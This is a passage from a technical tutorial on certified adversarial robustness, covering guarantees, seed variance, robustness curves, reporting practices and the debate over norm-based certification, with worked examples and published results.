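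The required sample size depends on how rare confidently classified but fragile inputs must be and how sure one wants to be of this, but not on the number of features, the number of classes or the type of model. To show with 99 percent probability that fewer than 1 percent of inputs are of this kind, the formula requires about 6,800 inputs, whether the model is a linear classifier or a large network. The measurements on those inputs must be repeated for each model, and they must be accurate. If an attack is used to estimate the distances to the decision boundary, it may overestimate them, so the conclusion covers only robustness to that attack.

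### Guarantees on average

Blohm and colleagues' result covers a population of inputs and does not certify any particular one. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a similar limitation to reduce the computation that randomized smoothing needs. They replace most of its calculations with a quick test, such as whether the model's confidence on one noisy copy of the input exceeds a threshold. They use a sample of unlabelled inputs to set the threshold so that, on average, the share of cases in which the test approves an input whose label an attacker has changed stays within a chosen limit.

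With this share set to 5 percent, they compared the methods on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14:

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Model runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | For each image | 70.06% | 2,000 |
| Quick test alone | On average | 56.11% | 51 |
| Quick test, then smoothing if it rejects the image | On average | 72.35% | 829 |

Of the 51 runs, 50 are for choosing the label and only one is for the certificate.

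An approval from the quick test does not prove that an image is robust. The 5 percent limit on false approvals is a percentage of all inputs, so if the test approves 56 percent of inputs, up to about 9 percent of its approvals could be false. The limit also doesn't apply to each class separately. Among 10,000 images in ten equally large classes, 500 false approvals could all fall in the same class and affect half of its images.

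The guarantee also assumes that the inputs, before any attack, come from the same source as the sample used to set the threshold. An attacker who can choose which image to submit could look for one that the test wrongly approves and submit it repeatedly. The threshold depends on the model's scores, so a different model needs a new threshold, although the method for finding it stays the same.

### Limits for a whole family of models

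Some results do hold for many models at once without anyone having to examine them one by one. Most of these are upper limits on robustness. (The convex-hull floor for linear classifiers is an exception.)

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, prove such a limit for the average ℓ2 distance of linear classifiers. The argument is simplest when two classes are equally common and the classifier makes no errors. The distance at an input x with the label y, which is +1 or −1, is then y(w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. When we average this over all inputs, the b terms cancel, which leaves

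average distance = w·(m₊ − m₋) / (2‖w‖₂) ≤ ‖m₊ − m₋‖₂ / 2

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two classes. No linear classifier without errors can therefore have an average distance greater than half the distance between the class averages.

In the earlier data set with four inputs, the class averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0, 0.25), so the limit is about 1.40. The average distance is 1.25 for f and 0.625 for g. A classifier with w = (2, 1) and b = −3 reaches the limit. All three classifiers satisfy the same inequality, so we cannot use it to tell which of them is robust.

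A classifier that makes errors can exceed this limit, since one that always predicts the same class is perfectly robust. Fawzi and colleagues allow for this by adding a term proportional to the error rate. For equally common classes and b = 0, the term is 2M times the error rate, where M is the largest ℓ2 norm an input can have.

The limit applies only to linear classifiers. Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with images of a line, in which every pixel is slightly brighter if the line is vertical and slightly darker if it is horizontal. Suppose the images have 2 by 2 pixels and the shift is 0.05 in each direction. The class averages are then 0.2 apart, so no error-free linear classifier can have an average distance above 0.1. Such a classifier has to rely on overall brightness. A quadratic classifier, whose score includes products of pixels, can recognise the direction of the line and has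 an average distance of 0.71. Quadratic classifiers have their own limit, which depends on the average products of pairs of features.

Fawzi and colleagues found the same pattern in classifiers that distinguish handwritten 4s from 5s. On images scaled to an ℓ2 norm of 1, the average perturbation needed to change the label was 0.08 for a linear support vector machine and 0.32 for the most robust nonlinear one. These figures come from a search that may miss the smallest perturbation.

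### Limits for every classifier

Other limits hold for any classifier, such as the earlier ceiling on the distances of two inputs with different labels. If the two inputs are at most 2ε apart, an attacker who can move each by up to ε can move them to the same point, so every classifier mislabels at least one.

For two classes, the largest number of such pairs that don't share an input is a lower bound on the number of errors an attacker can force. In the data set with four inputs, only (2, 2) and (0, 0.5) are close enough when ε = 1.3, so every classifier has an error rate of at least 25 percent under attack. When ε = 1.6, the attacker can also bring (3, 1) and (0, 0) together, and the minimum rises to 50 percent. For general distributions, finding the best way to pair the classes is an optimal transport problem.

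With more than two classes, counting pairs can underestimate the errors an attacker can force. If an attacker can move three inputs from three classes to one point, a classifier must get at least two of them wrong. Counting pairs that share no input would find only one error, because any two pairs drawn from three inputs overlap. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends earlier multiclass results, which count errors, to other measures of loss. These include cross-entropy, the one most often used in training, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct class.

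For a finite data set, the calculation assigns each input a probability that a model can still give to its correct class under attack. Whenever an attacker can move several inputs from different classes to one point, their probabilities must add up to at most 1. The bound is the lowest average loss possible within these constraints. In the example with ε = 1.3, (2, 2) and (0, 0.5) get 1/2 each and the other two inputs get 1. The average loss is therefore (2·ln 2)/4, or about 0.35, and no model can achieve a lower one on these data under attack.

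The number of constraints can be very large when there are many classes. Leaving out the constraints for larger groups of inputs makes the calculation easier and still gives a valid bound, though possibly a weaker one.

These bounds can show that a reported figure is wrong. If someone claimed a certified accuracy of 90 percent on the four inputs at a radius above 1.3, we could reject the claim without examining the model, since no classifier can exceed 75 percent. A figure below the limit could still be wrong, and checking it requires a certificate for the model itself.

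## What can be concluded from a robustness figure measured on one model?

A correctly computed certified accuracy of 90 percent describes one set of weights on one set of test inputs, for one norm and one radius. People often read more into such a figure, and may take it as evidence about a training method, a ranking of models, a property of particular inputs, or a summary of everything the model can withstand.

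### "This architecture or training method is robust"

At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the earlier classifier f has a certified accuracy of 100 percent on the four example inputs, and g has 50 percent. Both are linear classifiers that label all four inputs correctly, so neither figure describes linear classifiers in general. But the weights of f and g are made up, and a fixed training method might produce similar models each time.

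Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, tested this expectation. They trained ten small ResNets with four layers on MNIST, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Training stopped when a network reached 99.4 percent test accuracy. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the first 100 test images, with a limit of five minutes per image. They repeated the experiment with photographs of the surface of Mars, where the task is to recognise frost. The table shows some of the results for ℓ∞ perturbations. "Spread" means the standard deviation across the ten networks, in percentage points:

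| Images | Radius | Average share certified | Spread in share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 |

The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a spread of only 0.057 points, but a certified share measured on one of them would have been a poor guide to the other nine. (For Mars frost, the spread in accuracy was 0.198 points.)

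The networks may differ less than these figures suggest, because a moderate difference in distance can cause a large difference in certified share at a single radius. The average certified share falls by 59 points between radii of 0.006 and 0.008, or about 30 points for every 0.001. If a network's distances were all 0.001 (about 14 percent) longer than average, its certified share at 0.007 would be about 30 points higher.

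Some of the spread may also come from the verifier. Le and Cao count the images for which the verifier found a proof, so an image it could not settle in five minutes seems to count as a failure. A network that is robust but hard to verify would then get a low score.

For the Mars images, much of the spread could be due to chance. If ten equally robust networks each had a 50 percent chance of passing the test on each image, independently of the others, the spread over 100 images would be 5 points. The measured spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii.

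One response to this variation is to train several networks and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this amounts to tuning the seed on the test set. Each certificate is still a valid proof for the chosen network and image, but the percentage is likely to be too high as an estimate for new images, because the choice favours a network that happens to suit these 100. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of images would remove this bias.

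Le and Cao tested whether a random seed that gives good results on some images also does so on others by comparing the networks' results on the first 50 images with those on the other 50. The correlation was at least 0.966 for MNIST but ranged from 0.311 to 0.834 for Mars frost. (Another passage in the paper gives 0.963 and 0.455 for the two data sets.) With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.311 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8, so the question remains open for Mars frost.

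Variation between seeds also matters when researchers compare training methods. Le and Cao list eleven papers that report improvements of 2 to 10 points in certified robustness, none with a confidence interval. If the spread between seeds is s, the difference between single runs of two equally good methods has a spread of s√2. For s = 6, as in most of the Mars results, that is about 8.5 points, and only one of the eleven improvements is clearly larger. Averaging n runs of each method reduces the spread to s√(2/n), so 12 runs per method would reduce it to about 2.5 points.

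This does not show that the eleven improvements were due to chance. Le and Cao used one architecture and ordinary training, whereas the papers they list generally train networks specifically for certification, and such networks may vary less between seeds. But without results for several seeds, readers cannot tell whether chance explains the improvements.

### "Model A is more robust than model B"

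Comparing two particular models avoids the problem of seeds, because the weights are fixed. But the ranking can still depend on the radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, therefore recommend comparing whole robustness curves. For a classifier f, the robustness curve gives the robust error at every radius ε:

R(ε) = share of inputs x with true label y for which f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x

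At ε = 0, the curve gives the ordinary error rate. It never falls as ε grows, because a larger radius allows more perturbations. A robustness figure is one point on this curve.

Risse and colleagues took five published CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training. The region penalty in the table is the one from Croce and colleagues that keeps inputs away from the edges of linear regions. The figures are robust errors under ℓ∞ attacks, so lower is better:

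| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Provable defence of Wong and Kolter | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Region penalty with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Region penalty for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

The adversarially trained network is the best of the five at 1/255. At 4/255, the network with the provable defence is 11 points better than it, and at 8/255 the adversarially trained network is worse than every network except the ordinarily trained one. All three radii are in the range researchers commonly use for CIFAR-10, so an author could pick the one that favours a preferred method.

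These errors come from attacks, so each is a lower bound on the true robust error. To prove that model A is more robust than model B on a test set at some radius, one must show that A's certified accuracy is higher than B's accuracy under attack. Comparing their certified accuracies is not enough, because B's certificates may be looser than A's.

Two classifiers' curves of robust error against radius can cross any number of times. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there are a data set and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every radius in the first set and the other has the lower robust error at every radius in the second. Their construction uses a single feature, with all negative inputs on the left and all positive inputs on the right. One classifier's boundary is near the negative inputs and the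 other's is near the positive inputs. At the radii in both sets, each classifier's errors come only from the inputs near its own boundary, so one can choose where the curves cross by placing the two groups of inputs at suitable distances.

Even for linear classifiers, the crossings depend on the norm. As noted earlier, a change of norm multiplies all of a two-class linear classifier's distances by one factor. This stretches the curve, but the factor can differ between classifiers. Take two of the maximum-margin classifiers from the earlier example, one with w = (1, 0) and b = −1, the other with w = (1, 1) and b = −2.25. The table lists their distances at the four inputs, from smallest to largest:

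| Norm | w = (1, 0) | w = (1, 1) | Which is more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 1.13 | (1, 0), or a tie, at every radius |
| ℓ2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.24, 1.24, 1.24, 1.59 | (1, 1) at radius 1.1, (1, 0) at 1.8 |
| ℓ1 | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.75, 1.75, 1.75, 2.25 | (1, 1), or a tie, at every radius |

The curves cross only in ℓ2. In each of the other two norms, one classifier is never worse than the other, but which one depends on the norm. Risse and colleagues give a similar example in which the curves of two linear classifiers cross in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

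Risse and colleagues examined 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences and found that 12 reported results for only one radius. A model can also be fitted to a commonly used radius. The robustness curves of two networks trained for a radius of 0.1 changed slope at about that radius, which suggests that training may have pushed the decision boundary just far enough to pass the test.

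A ranking is safe if one curve stays below the other over all the radii that matter for the application, and those radii depend partly on the data. In the traffic-sign images that Risse and colleagues examined, the closest pair from different classes was 0.07 apart in ℓ∞, compared with 0.88 for MNIST. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable goal for MNIST, but no classifier could achieve it on all the traffic signs.

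### "This input is robust"

An input's robustness depends on the model, even when the input seems robust in itself, as a clearly written digit does. The input (3, 1) is at an ℓ2 distance of 1.6 from the decision boundary of f but only 0.1 from that of g, so a guarantee that covers both classifiers cannot exceed 0.1. Covering more models can lower this figure but not raise it.

*Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (Raina and Gales, 2023) defines robust and vulnerable inputs relative to a set of models. An input is attackable for a model if its minimal adversarial distance is below a strict limit, and robust if the distance is above a second, much larger limit. It is universally attackable or universally robust if it meets the corresponding condition for every model in the set. The paper also considers inputs that are attackable only for the target model.

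To see whether such inputs can be predicted, they measured ℓ∞ distances on three networks with different architectures: VGG, ResNeXt and DenseNet. For each network, they trained a small detector that predicts from the network's internal representation whether an image is attackable. They then averaged the three detectors' predictions and tested them on new images and a fourth architecture, a wide ResNet. They also trained detectors for robust images. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are correct with the share of relevant images that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1:

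| Images to find | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackable on all four networks | 0.682 | 0.831 |
| Attackable only on the wide ResNet | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| Robust on all four networks | 0.251 | 0.565 |
| Robust only on the wide ResNet | 0.254 | 0.055 |

The detectors found almost none of the images that were attackable only on the wide ResNet. Using that network's own confidence did little better, with F1 scores of 0.010 and 0.018.

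However, F1 scores depend on how rare the relevant images are. If they make up a share p of the test set, flagging every image gives a score of 2p/(1 + p). Raina and Gales report the best score over all thresholds, including the one that flags everything, so a score of 0.006 means p is at most about 0.3 percent. At most about 30 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were therefore easy to attack only on the wide ResNet, and with so few to find, even a fairly good detector could score poorly. Almost every image that was easy to attack on this network was also easy to attack on at least one of the other three, as one would expect given that attacks transfer between models.

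The same calculation shows that few CIFAR-10 images were robust on all four networks. A detector for these images based on the wide ResNet's confidence had an F1 score of 0.030, so they made up at most about 1.5 percent of the test set.

The "robust" labels are also less reliable than the "attackable" ones. Raina and Gales measured distances with the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack that performed poorly in the earlier comparison. If this attack succeeds below their limit of 0.05, the image is attackable. But if the smallest successful perturbation it finds has size 0.4, the true distance could still be 0.04. When they switched to a stronger, multi-step attack, they lowered the limit for "robust" from 0.39 to 0.10. The order of the images changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.95 between the two attacks.

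For text, even the order of examples from easiest to hardest to attack depends on the attack method. In *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested four language models on film reviews and tweets with four attack methods. The easiest and hardest texts to attack largely differed between methods, and a detector trained with one method did not work for another. Raina and Gales attribute this to the methods' different rules for which changes to a text count as small.

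A verifier gives firmer evidence, because it bounds the distance from below as well. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used one to measure ℓ∞ distances for 12 MNIST networks without convolutional layers, on up to 100 training and 100 test images each. For each correctly classified image, they searched a grid of radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002:

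1. Verify the image at two radii in parallel, which divide the remaining range into three equal parts.
2. If the verifier proves robustness at one radius, discard all smaller ones. If it finds a counterexample, discard all larger ones.
3. Repeat until the largest radius with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample are next to each other on the grid.

In tests on the training images, this took an average of 12 verifier runs and almost two hours for each image on each network. Timeouts and other errors left a wider gap between the two radii in only 2.6 percent of cases across all images and networks.

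Bosman and colleagues then compared the order of the images between networks. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two networks put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, where it ranged from 0.13 to 0.72 depending on the pair of networks. So some images tend to be more robust than others across networks, but the tendency is often weak. For the pair with a correlation of 0.13, the distances on one network are almost useless for predicting those on the other.

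### "One number summarises the model"

An average distance does not show how the distances vary between inputs. On the four example inputs, f has ℓ2 distances of 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 and 1.8, and the classifier with w = (1, 0) and b = −1 has distances of 1, 1, 1 and 2. The average is 1.25 for both. At a radius of 0.8, f is robust on three inputs and the other classifier on all four, but at 1.3, f is robust on two and the other classifier on only one.

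Bosman and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks. At a radius of 0.012, one network was robust on all of its correctly classified training images and another on 93 percent. At 0.04, the first was robust on 49 percent and the second on 66 percent. The second network had the highest median distance of the 12 networks, although its smallest distance was relatively low. The better choice between the two depends on how large a perturbation the application has to withstand.

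A few numbers might be enough if the distances always followed a known distribution. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve with only two parameters. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this could reduce the number of images that need verifying. But with 100 images or fewer per test, the test could easily miss moderate deviations, and most of the adversarially trained networks they examined did not fit this distribution. Even a perfect fit would only give the share of new images above a given distance and would not certify any of them.

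For larger networks, the distribution itself is uncertain. For 85 percent of test images on an adversarially trained traffic-sign network, the verifier left a gap between the largest radius it proved robust and the smallest radius at which it found a counterexample. The two bounds were 0.029 apart on average, about seven brightness levels out of 255.

In research on randomized smoothing, a common summary is the average certified radius, which counts misclassified inputs as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show how misleading it can be. They compare two classifiers on data with two equally common classes, using noise with σ = 1. One always predicts the same class, so it is right half the time and never changes its answer. The other gives the correct label for 90 percent of the noisy copies of every input, so the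 smoothed classifier is always right. The average radius depends on how many noisy copies one uses:

| Noisy copies per input | Always the same class | Correct on 90 percent of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order reverses twice. Beyond 200 copies, the useless classifier stays ahead, and its average radius grows without limit as the number of copies increases.

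This happens because the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p) rises steeply when p, the probability of the most common label, is close to 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that methods with a higher average radius on CIFAR-10 did worse on hard inputs than plain training with noise. To exploit this effect, they discarded hard images during training and gave easy ones more weight, and achieved the highest average radius reported for CIFAR-10. They recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set instead of the average radius, so that readers can calculate certified accuracy at any radius.

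### What to report, and when to certify again

A robustness figure is only meaningful if readers know what it refers to. A useful report would state:

- **The model:** the exact weights, for example with a checksum of the file, and every processing step from the raw input to the label.
- **The threat model:** the norm, the radius, any limits on the inputs and the units, since a radius of 1 means something different for pixel values up to 1 than for values up to 255.
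- **The inputs:** which ones, how many and how they were chosen, and whether misclassified inputs count as failures. If a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and 60 of those have a certificate, its certified accuracy is 60 percent, but some authors would leave out the errors and report 75 percent.
- **The method:** the tool, its version, the time limit and the number of undecided inputs. For randomized smoothing, this also includes the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the permitted chance of error.
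- **The arithmetic:** the number format, software and hardware, because rounding can invalidate a certificate.
- **The variation between seeds:** the average and spread over several training runs, if the claim is about a training method.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add that users need to know the computational demands, including computing time, memory and how much of the work can run in parallel. They also ask for context, because an ℓ2 radius of 2 is hard to interpret without knowing whether other inputs in the data lie within that distance.

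Because a certificate refers to fixed weights, it can expire without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator of a spam filter that uses f wants fewer false alarms and changes b from −5 to −9. The score at (3, 1) falls from 8 to 4, so the input is still "positive", but its ℓ2 distance drops from 1.6 to 0.8. The old certificate would now be false. The table shows which changes require a new one:

| Change | Does the old certificate still hold? |
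|---|---|
| Further training, pruning or rounding of the weights | No, unless a proven bound covers the change |
| Retraining with the same method and a new seed | No |
| Different preprocessing | No, if the certificate is for the raw input |
| Different number format, hardware or order of operations | Only if the proof allowed for it |
| A new input | No, each input needs its own certificate |
| A larger radius | No |
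| A different norm | Only at the converted radius, which may be much smaller |
| A smaller radius in the same norm | Yes |
| A newly invented attack within the threat model | Yes |

Recomputing a linear classifier's certificates after every update takes almost no time. For a neural network, it can take hours or days, so a developer who updates a model every week may not be able to keep its certificates current if the verifier is slow.

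### Is norm-based certification worth its cost?

Researchers disagree about how much these guarantees contribute to security. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) defend them in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* but acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway. Cullen and colleagues argue that today's guarantees may amount to "security theater".

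Mangal and colleagues see robustness to small perturbations as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. Attackers can also change an image in other ways, such as rotating it, but nobody has a formal definition of "looks the same to a person" that a proof could use. If a second model judged whether two images look the same, an attacker could try to fool both models. Methods for small perturbations also help with some other changes. For example, one can describe a rotation by its angle and certify a range of angles.

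They mainly argue that a proof ends the cycle of new defences and new attacks, at least within the threat model. They prove that if the classes are at least 2ε apart and perturbations up to ε never change the true class, then the certified accuracy at radius ε is a lower bound on the accuracy under any attack of that size. A test set only estimates this certified accuracy. At 95 percent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality allows the true figure to be up to about 12 points below the estimate with 100 test inputs, or 1.2 points below it with 10,000.

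Cullen and colleagues object that in practice nobody knows the true class, and that an adversarial example can itself receive a certificate. Suppose an attacker moves the input (3, 1) by 2.6 units, straight towards the boundary of f and past it. The new input is (1.44, −1.08), where f has a score of −5 and predicts "negative" with a certified radius of 1.0. An operator who sees only this input and its certificate cannot tell that the input was altered.

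Mangal and colleagues have a partial answer, because certificates are symmetric. If the received input has a certified radius of 1.0 and the attacker moved it by less than 1.0, the original input is within that radius and must have the same label. The attack above worked only because it moved the input by 2.6. Perturbations smaller than ε therefore cannot change the predictions of a system that rejects every input without a certificate of radius ε, even though the system cannot detect which inputs have been altered. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds if the attacker respects the limit. The two groups disagree largely about whether real attackers do, and whether users will understand that the guarantee depends on it.

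Attackers have good reasons to ignore the limit. They can use larger perturbations, another norm, or changes such as rotation that no norm describes well. Cullen and colleagues worry that a label such as "certified" will lead operators to drop other security measures. They agree that some protection is better than none, but think a false sense of security is likely to outweigh the gain. This is a prediction, since they offer no measurements of how users behave.

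They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no adversarial example exists, and recommend sharing them only with trusted users. Restricting access makes sense if the weights are secret. But anyone who has a linear classifier's weights can already compute the exact distance and the best perturbation, so hiding the certificate from them would achieve nothing.

The two sides disagree less about the computation certification requires than their papers' titles suggest. Mangal and colleagues agree that certifying a network after ordinary or adversarial training is often impractical. They cite verifiers that needed up to five minutes per input and still settled at most 80 percent of cases on a small network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when developers train the network for it, with a method fast enough to check every input during use. Cullen and colleagues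 note that such methods restrict the choice of architecture, whereas randomized smoothing works with almost any network but has to run it many times for each input.

These problems hardly arise for a linear classifier. An operator could compute an exact certificate for every incoming email and send any with a small certified radius to a human reviewer. This would catch borderline cases, including attacks that barely cross the boundary, but an attacker who changes enough words could still get a message through with a large one.
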